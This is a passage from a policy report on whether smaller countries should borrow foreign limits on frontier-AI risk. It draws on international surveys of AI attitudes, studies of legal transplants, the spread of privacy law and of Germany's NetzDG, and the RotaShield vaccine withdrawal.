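| South Korea | 21 | 16 | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| India | 35 | 19 | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
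| Kenya | 49 | 31 | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Nigeria | 32 | 24 | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| South Africa | 34 | 30 | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
| Brazil | 30 | 48 | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |

Pew's data on worry about AI does not cover China. In a 2024 online poll by Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. That question was about expected benefit, so the answers don't show how worried Chinese respondents were.

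Trust varies more between countries than concern about AI does. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, the share of people who were mainly concerned about AI ranged from 16 to 50 percent. Trust in China ranged from 7 percent in Japan to 79 percent in Nigeria, and trust in one's own country from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India.

Kenyans and Nigerians trusted all three foreign powers to regulate AI more than they trusted their own country, so a borrowed rule might be more popular there than a domestic one. Brazilians trusted the EU less than any other public in the survey did, although Brazil's AI bill draws on the EU's AI law. Poushter and colleagues found that trust in a foreign power to regulate AI depends largely on whether people already like that power, so these answers probably don't reflect opinions of particular laws.

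Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* finds from Pew's data that people in richer countries are more pessimistic about AI. If worry were a good guide to accepted risk, people in India and Nigeria would want looser limits than Americans, and a limit copied from the United States would be too strict for them. Brazil, where nearly half the public is mainly concerned about AI, would be an exception. The usual complaint about borrowed thresholds is instead that they tolerate too much harm for a small or poor country.

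Pew repeated the survey in 2026 with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). A median of 37 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 41 percent were equally concerned and excited. In seven middle-income countries where Pew asked about trust in foreign regulators, a median of 43 percent trusted China, 35 percent the United States and 34 percent the EU. Few governments seem to have adopted Chinese AI rules, so public trust evidently doesn't determine which country's laws they copy.

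Five days after Pew published these results, Gallup released a more positive poll, also of 37 countries. More adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Some of Gallup's figures cover only people who were aware of AI, and Pew had asked people to weigh excitement against concern. A government could cite one poll or the other to show that its public was keen on AI or anxious about it.

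### Problems in comparing the answers

Online polls miss people who are rarely online, and in poorer countries the people who are online tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the rest. Suppose 30 percent of a country is online and 70 percent of that group trusts AI, while only 40 percent of everyone else does. The share of the whole population that trusts AI is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49 percent, but an online poll would find 70 percent. Ipsos warns that its samples in many middle-income countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Pew avoided much of this problem by interviewing people face to face in ten countries, including Kenya, India and Brazil. But it interviewed people by telephone in most of Europe, which could distort comparisons because people may be less willing to criticise their government to a stranger at the door.

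Missing answers can also distort a comparison. In India, 26 percent of respondents did not answer the question about concern and excitement. Leaving these respondents out raises the share who were mainly concerned from 19 to 26 percent.

Translation adds another difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a question about "AI safety" might make one respondent think of accidents and another think of foreign hackers.

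People in different countries also use rating scales differently. A 1995 study by Chen, Lee and Stevenson found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the middle of a scale more often than American students did. In Pew's survey, 61 percent of South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited, the highest share of any country surveyed. They may have mixed feelings, or just prefer moderate answers. A habit of agreeing with the interviewer could likewise inflate the trust Nigerians reported in foreign powers, but it can't fully explain it, because fewer than half said they trusted their own country.

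Survey results can vary widely within one country. In Australia, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64 percent of people said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up from 52 percent in 2024. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reported 46 percent. This 18-point gap is more than half the gap between the most and least worried countries in Pew's 2025 survey.

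Most of these questions are about everyday AI, which is the largest problem with applying the answers to frontier law. Pew described AI to respondents as technology that learns human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". A person who is relaxed about voice assistants may still oppose any risk of an engineered pandemic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk had the least. People may consider extinction unlikely or prefer not to think about it, so this finding doesn't mean that they would accept the risk.

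### Differences within countries

In Greece, 59 percent of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18 percent of those under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea. Greece is an extreme case, though, and the age gap in the United States was seven points.

A fairer comparison uses all 25 countries. If each counts equally, an average of 34.7 percent of people were mainly concerned, and the variance of the national percentages, a measure of how far they spread around that average, is about 0.0091. The total variance for a yes-or-no answer with this average is 0.347 × 0.653, or about 0.227. The share that lies between countries is:

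0.0091 ÷ 0.227 ≈ 0.04

Nationality accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in whether a person is mainly concerned about AI, so knowing that someone is Kenyan helps little in guessing their view.

This weakens the idea that each nation has its own attitude to AI risk that a foreign law would violate. Any single limit, borrowed or not, will displease many people in the country that adopts it. But the share of variation explained by nationality is likely to look small whenever the answers are yes or no, and legislatures respond to majorities. If 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another wanted a ban, nationality would again account for only 4 percent of the variation, yet the two parliaments might reasonably vote in opposite ways.

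### Direct questions about catastrophe

The Australian survey that Noetel describes gives the most direct figures on accepted risk. About half the respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support a 50-year delay.

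The same survey found that 94 percent wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. A 1 percent risk is 300,000 times as high. Yet if only half the sample rejected that risk when the benefits were very large, at least four in ten people must have wanted aviation-level safety without rejecting it. These answers may be consistent, since one question offered enormous benefits and the other offered none. But a legislator who wanted a single figure for acceptable risk would get very different ones depending on the question.

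Noetel, who worked on the survey, uses it to argue for stronger regulation. People also find small probabilities hard to judge. A commenter on *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a post about an earlier survey in the series, doubted that most people could judge probabilities between 0.001% and 10% well. The commenter appears to be one of the researchers.

Researchers could avoid this problem by showing each person only one probability. They could describe a model's benefits, state that it carries a given yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and ask whether the government should allow it. Different groups would see different chances, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The chance at which half of a country's respondents said yes would be a rough measure of the risk its public accepts. With 933 people in five equal groups, each result would have a margin of error of about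 seven percentage points, so two countries would have to differ by about ten points at the same probability for researchers to be reasonably confident that the difference was real. Asking the same question about a dam or a nuclear plant would help to separate attitudes to AI from general tendencies in how people answer such questions.

Other surveys measure how large people think the risk is, not how much of it they would accept. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), one in four Australians said AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, including some in government, and asked them to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An official who gave catastrophe five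 points was estimating its likelihood, and might have considered even a 1% chance intolerable.

Studies also define catastrophe differently. The same group of researchers set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $100 billion. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, in the Journal of Cyber Policy, describes an Australian exercise that counted a risk as catastrophic if it killed more than 1,000 Australians a year or did over $20 billion of economic harm. Both studies' thresholds are far above SB 53's. A survey would have to use the law's definition for its answers to be comparable with the law.

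### Whether harm that crosses borders calls for one limit

Even if countries differ in how much AI risk their people accept, the differences may not matter for the worst risks. If a model helped someone release an engineered virus, the virus would reach cautious and permissive countries alike. Kenya cannot have a 0.01% risk of that pandemic while the United States has a 1% risk. Because countries share the risk, there is a good case for one limit.

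The case for a common limit is weaker for harms that stay in one place, such as a cyberattack on the port of Mombasa or fraud in Swahili. Even in a pandemic, countries would not suffer equally. Suppose a virus has a 0.1% chance of being released each year and would kill one person in 1,000 in a country with good hospitals and five in 1,000 in a country without them. The expected toll is one death a year per million people in the first country and five in the second. The balance of risk and benefit can therefore differ between countries even under a common limit, as it has for some vaccines.

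Countries that agree to share one limit must still decide who sets it. If three countries would accept risks of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, they could use the strictest limit (0.01%), the middle one (0.1%) or the average (0.37%). Using the strictest limit gives the most cautious country a veto, while the average depends almost entirely on the most permissive country's figure. At present the developer's home jurisdiction largely decides by default. It also receives most of the taxes and jobs, so it has a reason to accept more risk than a dependent state would, even if people in both places felt the same about disasters.

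Australians seem to want both international and national control of AI. Melbourne Business School, drawing on Gillespie and colleagues' survey, reports that 76 percent expect international laws on AI and 80 percent expect oversight by their government and existing regulators. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* included a sharper question about whether a country should work with others on global problems even if that means giving up some sovereignty. A similar question about a binding limit on AI risk would be more useful than another poll on excitement and concern.

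None of the three main powers could set such a limit with broad public trust. In 13 of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, more than half the public trusted the EU to regulate AI. The same was true of the United States in seven countries and China in four.

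## Statistics and text comparisons from data protection and platform law

Frontier-AI laws have almost no track record, but researchers have had more time to study earlier cases of countries borrowing foreign laws. European legal codes spread across the world in the nineteenth century, privacy laws have spread since the 1970s, and other countries began imitating a German social media law within weeks.

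### The transplant effect

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2003) studied why legal institutions work better in some countries than in others. Earlier research had emphasised whether a country's law came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian tradition. They proposed that how a country received its law mattered more, and tested this on 49 non-socialist countries.

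They classified ten countries, including France, Germany and the United States, as "origins" that had developed their legal systems largely at home. The other 39 were "transplants". A transplant counted as receptive if it adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan was receptive because it adapted its law. Its drafters began with French models, switched mainly to German ones, and left room for local custom. Australia was receptive because English settlers brought English law with them. Colombia was unreceptive because it copied Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly, and its few changes showed little understanding of their effect on business. Overall, 11 transplants were receptive and 28 were not.

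Berkowitz and colleagues measured how well institutions worked by combining five ratings from 1980–95, which covered courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts. Unreceptive transplants scored 3.0 points lower on this index, or 70 percent of a standard deviation, after controlling for legal tradition and OECD membership. French law was associated with a score 48 percent of a standard deviation lower. With ratings from 1997–98, the gaps were 87 percent of a standard deviation for unreceptive transplants and 35 percent for French law.

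Receptive transplant countries did about as well as origin countries, so copying by itself did not predict weak institutions. In 19 of 22 comparisons of shareholder and creditor rights, the laws on paper did not differ significantly between origin countries and the types of transplant. Comparing only the statutes would therefore have missed most of the gap in how well the institutions worked.

The study links weaker institutions to lower income. Colombia's income per person was $1,400 in 1994, and the model predicts what it would have been if the country had received its law as Japan did:

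$1,400 × e^(0.329 × 3.017) ≈ $3,800

Here 3.017 is the loss in institutional quality, and 0.329 is the estimated effect of each point on the logarithm of income.

That prediction relies on a classification that other scholars could dispute. The researchers decided which countries had adapted their law while knowing which ones now had good courts. But when they recoded several doubtful cases, including Mexico, Spain and the United States, the results hardly changed. A more serious problem is that the settlers who brought familiar law to Australia and Canada also had capital, schooling and trade links with Britain, any of which could explain better institutions.

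Controlling for OECD membership doesn't solve this. Eighteen of the 21 origins and receptive transplants were members, compared with four of the 28 unreceptive ones, so the two influences are hard to separate in a sample of 49. Membership may also be a result of good institutions. The study also covers entire legal systems, many of them imposed by colonial powers, whereas a parliament that copies one AI statute can amend it the next year.

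The paper suggests that states borrow laws from a country with a similar legal heritage, or else spend heavily on information and training before adopting them.

### How much privacy laws resemble the EU's

Privacy law is a closer comparison because most governments adopted it recently and by choice. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counts 172 countries with a national law by March 2025, 52 years after Sweden passed the first. An average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first such law since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. IAPP's *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory* gives a total of 179, but it covers 240 jurisdictions, some of which are not countries. According to Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, revisions of existing laws have become more important than new laws because so few countries still lack one.

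In 2012 Greenleaf looked for ten features that the EU's 1995 privacy directive had added to earlier international texts, such as limits on automated decisions. Siegmann and Anderljung report that, of 33 non-European laws, 19 had at least seven of these features and 13 had at least nine. These counts do not show where the laws came from.

E-International Relations published a similar study of 58 laws and bills from 2016 to 2020 that added company data protection officers as an eleventh feature. On average, each feature appeared in 84 percent of the texts, compared with 70 percent in Greenleaf's sample. The match was closer in countries that traded more with the EU. This is consistent with economic pressure, but these countries also tended to be more digitalised and more democratic, and the study did not separate these influences statistically.

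McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, compared the wording itself. They also supplied what Silva's comparison of AI policies lacked, a set of benchmarks. One of their measures, the Jaccard distance, is:

distance = 1 − (sequences in both texts ÷ sequences in either text)

A sequence is a short run of text. If two laws each contain 1,000 different sequences and share 400, together they contain 1,600 different sequences, and the distance between them is 1 − 400 ÷ 1,600 = 0.75. The last column below reverses this calculation to convert each distance into shared sequences, assuming texts of equal length.

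| Pair of texts | Distance | Shared per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India's 1956 Companies Act and Britain's of 1948, a known copy | 0.541 | 629 |
| Singapore's 2001 corporate governance code and Britain's of 2000, a known influence | 0.632 | 538 |
| Average pair of data-protection laws | 0.752 | 397 |
| The first US copyright act (1790) and Britain's Statute of Anne (1710), a known influence | 0.768 | 377 |
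| A US and a German tax provision, unrelated | 0.926 | 138 |

The average pair of privacy laws is therefore much more alike than two unrelated laws, but less alike than a statute and its copy. The share of near-copies depends on the measure. About 14 percent of pairs passed the researchers' cut-off on this measure, and 1.4 percent did on another.

McNicholas and Crum conclude that regional groups of similar laws are more common than direct copies of the EU's text. For example, the laws of Barbados and of Antigua and Barbuda both allow the use of personal data to administer justice or to exercise a function conferred by law. One country may have copied the other, or both may have followed Britain's Data Protection Act of 1998, which contains nearly the same two phrases and implemented the EU directive.

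### Pressure, learning or imitation

In McNicholas and Crum's data, the most similar pairs of privacy laws were 3.5 years apart on average, compared with more than eight years for agreements on tribal casinos in the United States and at least 28 for bills of rights. The researchers infer from the short gaps that legislatures mostly copied without waiting for results, which is emulation rather than learning. But most privacy laws are recent, so the gaps would be short whatever the reason for copying. A government under pressure from the EU would also copy quickly.

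The best-documented pressure comes from adequacy decisions, in which the European Commission allows personal data to flow freely to a non-EU country. Japan already had a privacy law, but it had to add supplementary rules for data transferred from the EU. Schwartz (2019) finds that these decisions gave the EU leverage, though the EU negotiated with each country and applied the standard flexibly. *EU adequacy assessments* adds that the Commission considered trade and approved some arrangements that fell short of EU standards.

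Adequacy may increase digital trade substantially. Ferracane et al. (2023) used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance, and found that adequacy was associated with 6 to 14 percent more digital trade. Most of the effect came from arrangements between the EU and the United States, which has no comprehensive federal privacy law and had negotiated special terms instead of copying the EU's rules.

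Few of the countries that copied the EU's data protection rules have received an adequacy decision in return. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, counts 16 decisions in force, only two of them for countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay. No country in sub-Saharan Africa has one, although the EU supported Kenya's law and later praised it as a model. The hope of adequacy may still have motivated Kenya, but so few countries have succeeded that it is a weak explanation for 172 data protection laws.

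Domestic demand is another possible explanation. *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia* (2024) argues for looking beyond the Brussels effect to regional forces, including learning and the spread of digital services.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result | Can it separate pressure from learning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenleaf, 2012 | 33 non-European laws | Count of ten EU features | 19 laws had at least seven | No |
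| E-International Relations | 58 laws and bills, 2016–2020 | Count of 11 EU features, checked against trade | Features present in 84 percent of texts on average | No, though the link with trade hints at pressure |
| McNicholas and Crum | 148 data-protection laws, up to 2024 | Shared wording and timing | Closest pairs 3.5 years apart | It counts against learning but can't rule out pressure |
| Schwartz | Negotiations up to 2019, chiefly with Japan and the United States | Case studies | EU leverage, flexibly applied | Yes, but only for these cases |
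| Ferracane et al. | Countries with and without adequacy, up to 2023 | Gravity model | 6 to 14 percent more digital trade | No, it measures the reward and not the motive |

### Budgets, staff and fines

Pisa, writing for the OECD, observes that poorer countries have adopted privacy laws much faster over the past decade, while the effects of weak implementation remain uncertain. Several African data protection authorities have had too little money to do their work. According to Bhatti, Kenya's authority reported in its 2022–2025 plan that it lacked 76 percent of the resources it needed. Egypt passed its law in 2020 and still had no authority two years later. Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 transfers of data abroad in 2022 and issued no fines.

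European authorities are much better staffed. They employed 3,535 people in 2019, according to E-International Relations, or roughly one for every 130,000 residents. At that ratio, Kenya's authority would have more than 400 employees.

Some authorities have enforced the law despite small budgets. In September 2023 Kenya's data protection authority fined a digital lender nearly 3 million shillings, about $20,000, for taking people's contact details from third parties and sending them threatening messages. Nigeria's consumer protection commission investigated Meta together with the country's data protection authority and fined it $220 million in July 2024. Meta suggested in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, but a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025.

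Argentina's privacy law weakened even though its text stayed the same. The law, passed in 2000, capped fines at 100,000 pesos, then worth $100,000. By the end of 2024, inflation and devaluation had reduced that to about $100. The European Commission had nevertheless confirmed in January of that year that Argentina's protection was still adequate.

Brazil's parliament passed its privacy law in 2018, but the country's authority issued its first fine only five years later, when a small telemarketing company had to pay 14,400 reais (about $3,000). In July 2024, the authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train its AI models or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, a trivial sum for Meta. It lifted the order the following month after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object. The borrowed law still gave Brazil, which has no frontier developer, some control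 over how a foreign company trained its models.

### The case that copying raised costs

Bhatti wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF, the think tank that urged South Korea to drop its compute threshold. The Center wants poorer countries to develop flexible regional data and AI rules instead of adopting EU-style ones wholesale. Bhatti calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism" and argues that copied privacy laws cost small firms money and take up small regulators' time, while helping foreign companies that already know the rules. In Brazil, for example, the number of Western firms selling privacy technology rose from zero to 17 in 2021, while there were four domestic ones.

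The argument about small firms is plausible, but much of the evidence measures other things. Bhatti cites falls of 8.1 percent in profits and 26 percent in data storage among European companies under the original GDPR. The report also attributes output losses of 9.1 percent in South Africa and 7.8 percent in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018 to restrictions on data. Neither country's privacy law can have caused those losses, because South Africa's main rules took effect only in 2020 and Indonesia did not pass its comprehensive law until 2022.

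Kenya is the report's main example of a country that lost its advantage. Bhatti says start-ups there attracted more than $1 billion between 2012 and 2018, before the country copied the GDPR in 2019, but gives no figure for later years. Africa: The Big Deal, a database of start-up funding, recorded about $640 million for Kenya in 2024 alone, more than for any other African country. The law may have reduced investment in Kenya, but it didn't end the boom.

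Bhatti also criticises rules that keep data within a country for using up scarce data centres and electricity. The GDPR sets conditions for sending data abroad but does not generally require it to be stored in Europe. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) followed data-centre openings in 158 countries and found that transfer restrictions made no difference in most of them. The exceptions were economies they call "downstream", where about a third more centres opened after a country tightened its rules to the GDPR's level.

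*The Brussels effect in Africa*, by Ferracane, González Ugarte and van der Marel, provides stronger evidence of costs. Of the 54 African countries it studied, 36 had a comprehensive privacy law by 2023, up from seven in 2010. The paper used a gravity model to estimate whether countries with similar data rules traded more digital services with each other. Pairs in which both countries had a comprehensive law traded about 4 to 6 percent less, and the loss was concentrated among low-income pairs and pairs with different income levels. Pairs in which both countries put EU-style conditions on data transfers traded 6 to 8 percent less.

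The published version, *The Brussels effect in Africa* (2025), estimates that open data flows would increase digital trade within Africa by 10.3 percent, or about $125 million a year. That averages a little over $2 million for each of the continent's 54 countries.

These estimates are uncertain because the trade database fills gaps in African records with statistical guesses, some of which themselves come from gravity models. Countries may also have adopted privacy laws for reasons related to their trade. The paper acknowledges both problems and cites earlier research on 143 economies, in which strong domestic privacy law supported digital trade, especially alongside open data transfers. A low-income country might therefore do best to copy the EU's protections for individuals but not its conditions on data transfers to neighbours.

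### What citizens gained

The benefits of privacy law are harder to measure than its costs. A study of trade, for example, does not count the people whom a lender stops harassing. Most measurements of the benefits come from Europe. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) visited 525 popular websites from locations in several countries and counted connections to trackers, which record what people do online. The sites made 50.5 percent fewer of these connections when visited from Germany and Spain than when visited from countries outside the EU.

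Many sites evidently give Europeans more privacy and leave everyone else's unchanged. The study's term for this is a "Brussels shield". There was some wider influence, since 28 percent of the sites in the study showed cookie banners in every country, but a banner protects privacy much less than not tracking visitors does. The gap between Europeans and everyone else is a good argument for a national law.

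Kenya's experience with Worldcoin supports that argument. When the High Court ordered the project to delete its eye scans in 2025, it relied partly on a duty in the 2019 privacy law to assess the risks before processing sensitive data. Kenya took that duty from the GDPR. One case doesn't show that the law's benefits exceed its costs, but a calculation that omits such cases will make copying look worse than it is.

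### Germany's social media law and its imitators

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove illegal posts quickly after a complaint. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019), a report by Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss for the Danish think tank Justitia, identified 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar rules. Freedom House, which rates political freedom, considered the internet free in only three of them: Australia, France and the UK. A second edition in 2020 raised the total to 25.

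For some of these governments, the evidence of borrowing from Germany is strong. A Russian bill of July 2017 cited the German law, applied to networks with more than 2 million users, as Germany's did, and set a maximum fine of 50 million roubles, where Germany's was 50 million euros. In other cases, the resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing. Mchangama and Fiss included Vietnam because of its cybersecurity law, which other critics have compared with China's.

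Turkey's social media law of July 2020 shows what a government can leave out. Its supporters pointed to Germany as a precedent.

| | Germany, 2017 | Turkey, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks covered | More than 2 million registered users in the country | More than 1 million daily users in the country |
| Content covered | Posts that break listed sections of the criminal code | Posts that a court orders removed, or that a person says violate their privacy or personal rights |
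| Deadline | 24 hours if clearly illegal, otherwise usually seven days | 24 hours for a court order, 48 hours to answer a person's complaint |
| Difficult cases | The network may refer them to an independent review body | No such body |
| Refusing to name a local representative | Fine of up to €500,000 | Fines, then a ban on advertising, then a cut of up to 90 percent in bandwidth |
| Users' data | No duty to store it in the country | Networks must take steps to keep it in the country |

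Turkey dropped NetzDG's closed list of offences, its extra time for unclear cases and its independent review body, and added a penalty that would make a network almost unusable. Germany's independent courts provided another safeguard, which a state could not import by copying NetzDG. Germans whose posts had disappeared could ask these courts to restore them, and in 2021 the country's highest civil court ruled that Facebook had to tell users about removals and let them respond. In Turkey, a special class of judges, created in 2014, approved most blocking orders, and appeals went to another judge of the same kind.

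Turkey was restricting the internet before Germany had NetzDG. It blocked YouTube from 2008 to 2010, both Twitter and YouTube in 2014, and Wikipedia in April 2017, two months before the German parliament passed the law. NetzDG probably served mainly as an excuse, though it may have influenced the method, since fines and a local representative give a government continuous influence over a social network that it might otherwise have to block. Even an excuse can matter, because German diplomats who criticised the Turkish law had to explain why a similar duty was acceptable in Germany.

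To show that NetzDG caused new restrictions, researchers would need draft laws from before 2017 that changed after the German law appeared, or a comparison with equally repressive governments that did not imitate it. Mchangama and Fiss catalogue similar laws, which is useful but does not establish causation.

### Thousands of local firms and a few foreign developers

Privacy law covers thousands of local organisations, such as schools, banks and clinics, whereas frontier rules cover a handful of foreign developers. The evidence on the costs of privacy law therefore applies only partly to frontier rules. Small firms bear much of the burden of a privacy law, but a frontier law with California's compute threshold would impose no duties on them. Bhatti's argument is more relevant to Kenya's AI bill, which covers local companies that use AI, than to a law copied from SB 53.

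The data protection evidence on staffing also needs adjusting for frontier AI. Bhatti reports that India's privacy board must oversee about 600 million entities, while a frontier regulator might deal with fewer than ten. Such a regulator would need far fewer staff, but they would have to be able to judge a developer's safety tests.

Complaints are much less useful for regulating frontier AI. A Kenyan who receives a threatening message from a lender knows that something is wrong and can report it, so even a poorly funded authority hears about abuses. But Kenyans would not notice if a developer skipped a test for dangerous capabilities.

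Brazil's and Nigeria's actions against Meta are more encouraging for dependent states. Both governments had power over the company because it had many users and advertisers in their countries. A frontier developer with millions of paying customers in Brazil might also comply with a modest reporting duty rather than leave, but Fiji's market is too small for it to expect the same response.

Privacy law also suggests how AI laws may spread. If neighbours copy one another more than they copy Brussels, one country's flawed bill could spread its flaws to others. Had Kenya's AI bill passed, officials in Uganda or Tanzania might have copied it, including its broad category of high-risk farming apps. The transplant study suggests that slower procedures such as Brazil's committee of jurists and Chile's public hearings are worth the delay if they lead legislators to adapt the borrowed text.

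NetzDG resembles frontier-AI law more closely than privacy law does, because it applied to a few large companies, most of them foreign. Its history is a warning about what could happen when other governments copy the strongest powers in the EU AI Act. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the EU's courts can review its decisions. A government that copied this power without the court review could use it to remove a chatbot that criticised its ministers, and cite Europe as the precedent.

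## Borrowed safety judgments in vaccines, crops, aircraft and nuclear power

Regulators of vaccines, crops, aircraft and reactors regularly decide how many deaths are tolerable, a question that privacy and platform laws rarely have to settle. Smaller states have often relied on the decisions of larger ones. These industries are the closest precedent for importing a limit on the risk from frontier AI.

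### The RotaShield vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and infects nearly every child in the world by age five. In August 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed the first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield. Doctors soon reported cases of intussusception, in which one section of an infant's bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Hospitals can usually treat it, sometimes with surgery, but it can be fatal without treatment.

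The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first estimated one extra case of intussusception for every 2,500 children vaccinated against rotavirus, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005). Wyeth suspended distribution of the vaccine in July 1999, and a CDC advisory committee withdrew its recommendation in October. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) reports that an expert panel later settled on an excess risk of about 1 in 10,000 (range 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000).

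Whether that risk was worth taking depends on how many children rotavirus would otherwise kill. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) gives a figure of about 20 deaths a year in the United States, which has roughly 4 million births a year, or five deaths per million births. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (Parashar, Hummelman and colleagues, 2003) estimates that 1 child in 205 in low-income countries died of rotavirus before the age of five, or almost 4,900 deaths per million births.

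The fatality rate of the bowel obstruction also differs. Peter and Myers give 0.3 percent for developed countries and up to 54 percent for developing ones, where a sick infant may never reach a surgeon. For a low-income country, the calculation per million vaccinated infants is:

deaths caused = 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 × 0.54 = 54

deaths prevented = 1,000,000 ÷ 205 × 0.50 ≈ 2,439

The 0.50 is the assumed share of rotavirus deaths that the vaccine would have prevented. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) reports that later rotavirus vaccines were 50 to 64 percent effective in African and Asian trials. For the United States, the table uses an assumed 80 percent, which is within the range found against severe disease in RotaShield's own trials.

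| Per million vaccinated infants | United States | Low-income country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra bowel obstructions | 100 | 100 |
| Share of obstructions that are fatal | 0.3% | Up to 54% |
| Deaths caused | 0.3 | Up to 54 |
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 5 | 4,878 |
| Deaths prevented | 4 | 2,439 |
| Deaths prevented for each obstruction caused | 0.04 | 24 |

RotaShield would have prevented more deaths than it caused in both the United States and a low-income country. But in the United States, 25 infants would have suffered a bowel obstruction for each life the vaccine saved, whereas in a low-income country it would have saved 24 lives for each obstruction.

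These results do not depend much on the uncertain inputs. If the CDC's first estimate of 1 in 2,500 had been right and every resulting case of intussusception in a low-income country had been fatal, the vaccine would have caused 400 deaths per million infants and still prevented about 2,400. The true risk there may have been lower than in America. *Future of research into rotavirus vaccine*, published as part of a BMJ debate, argued that intussusception was probably already rarer in developing countries. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* (Clark, Tate and colleagues, 2019) includes an African study of a later vaccine that found no increase in risk.

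### Why the United States stopped, and what followed abroad

The American decision doesn't follow from the arithmetic, so officials must have given extra weight to something else. Murphy and colleagues also put rotavirus hospitalisations at 50,000 a year, or about 12,500 per million births. A vaccine that prevented only half of these would have kept more than 6,000 children per million out of hospital, while causing 100 obstructions.

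The health-policy scholar Jason Schwartz (2012) studied the committee transcripts and interviewed six former CDC officials and advisers. He found that concern for public confidence in vaccination as a whole had significantly shaped the decision, because several unrelated vaccine controversies were going on at the time. The concern was sensible, since measles might have killed more American children than rotavirus did if parents had lost faith in all vaccines. But it was a judgment about American parents in 1999, and a health ministry elsewhere had no reason to share it.

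The decision also included no limit on acceptable risk that another country could have examined. At a 2001 workshop, the British health official David Salisbury asked what risk of intussusception the United States would have accepted. Peter and Myers record the question but no answer.

The American withdrawal of RotaShield had nearly the effect of a ban abroad, because Wyeth stopped making the vaccine and a government that disagreed with the Americans could not buy it. The European Commission had authorised RotaShield for the whole EU in May 1999. Wyeth gave up the authorisation in November 2000 without ever having marketed the vaccine in Europe, according to *Withdrawal of the Marketing Authorisation* (2001), a notice from the EU's medicines agency, EMEA.

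At a February 2000 World Health Organization (WHO) meeting on rotavirus vaccines for developing countries, some health ministers were reluctant to use RotaShield, MIT Technology Review reports. An executive at a rival manufacturer blamed the lack of local data, since Wyeth had run most of its trials in the United States and Finland. *Rotavirus* (Parashar, Bresee and colleagues, 1998) does describe a trial of more than 2,200 underprivileged children in Venezuela, in which the vaccine was 88 percent effective against severe rotavirus diarrhoea. But results in other developing countries had varied, and oral vaccines often work less well in poor populations.

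VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* quotes the bioethicist Charles Weijer as calling it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard of caution where 1 child in 200 dies of rotavirus. By his worst-case estimate, the vaccine would have caused 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year worldwide, while rotavirus was causing 600,000.

The next vaccines, Rotarix and RotaTeq, reached the American market only years later. In *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, Bhan and Green (2011) accept that withdrawal was prudent in the United States but say that failing to test and deploy RotaShield elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. Millions seems too high. Parashar and Hummelman's team estimated that rotavirus killed 361,000 people a year in low-income countries. If half of all infants there had received the vaccine and it had halved their risk of dying from rotavirus, it would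 have prevented about 90,000 deaths a year, or some 630,000 over the seven years before a replacement became available. Vaccinating even half would have been hard, because RotaShield cost $38 a dose in the United States and each child needed three doses. By July 2011 no low-income country had added either replacement to its national programme.

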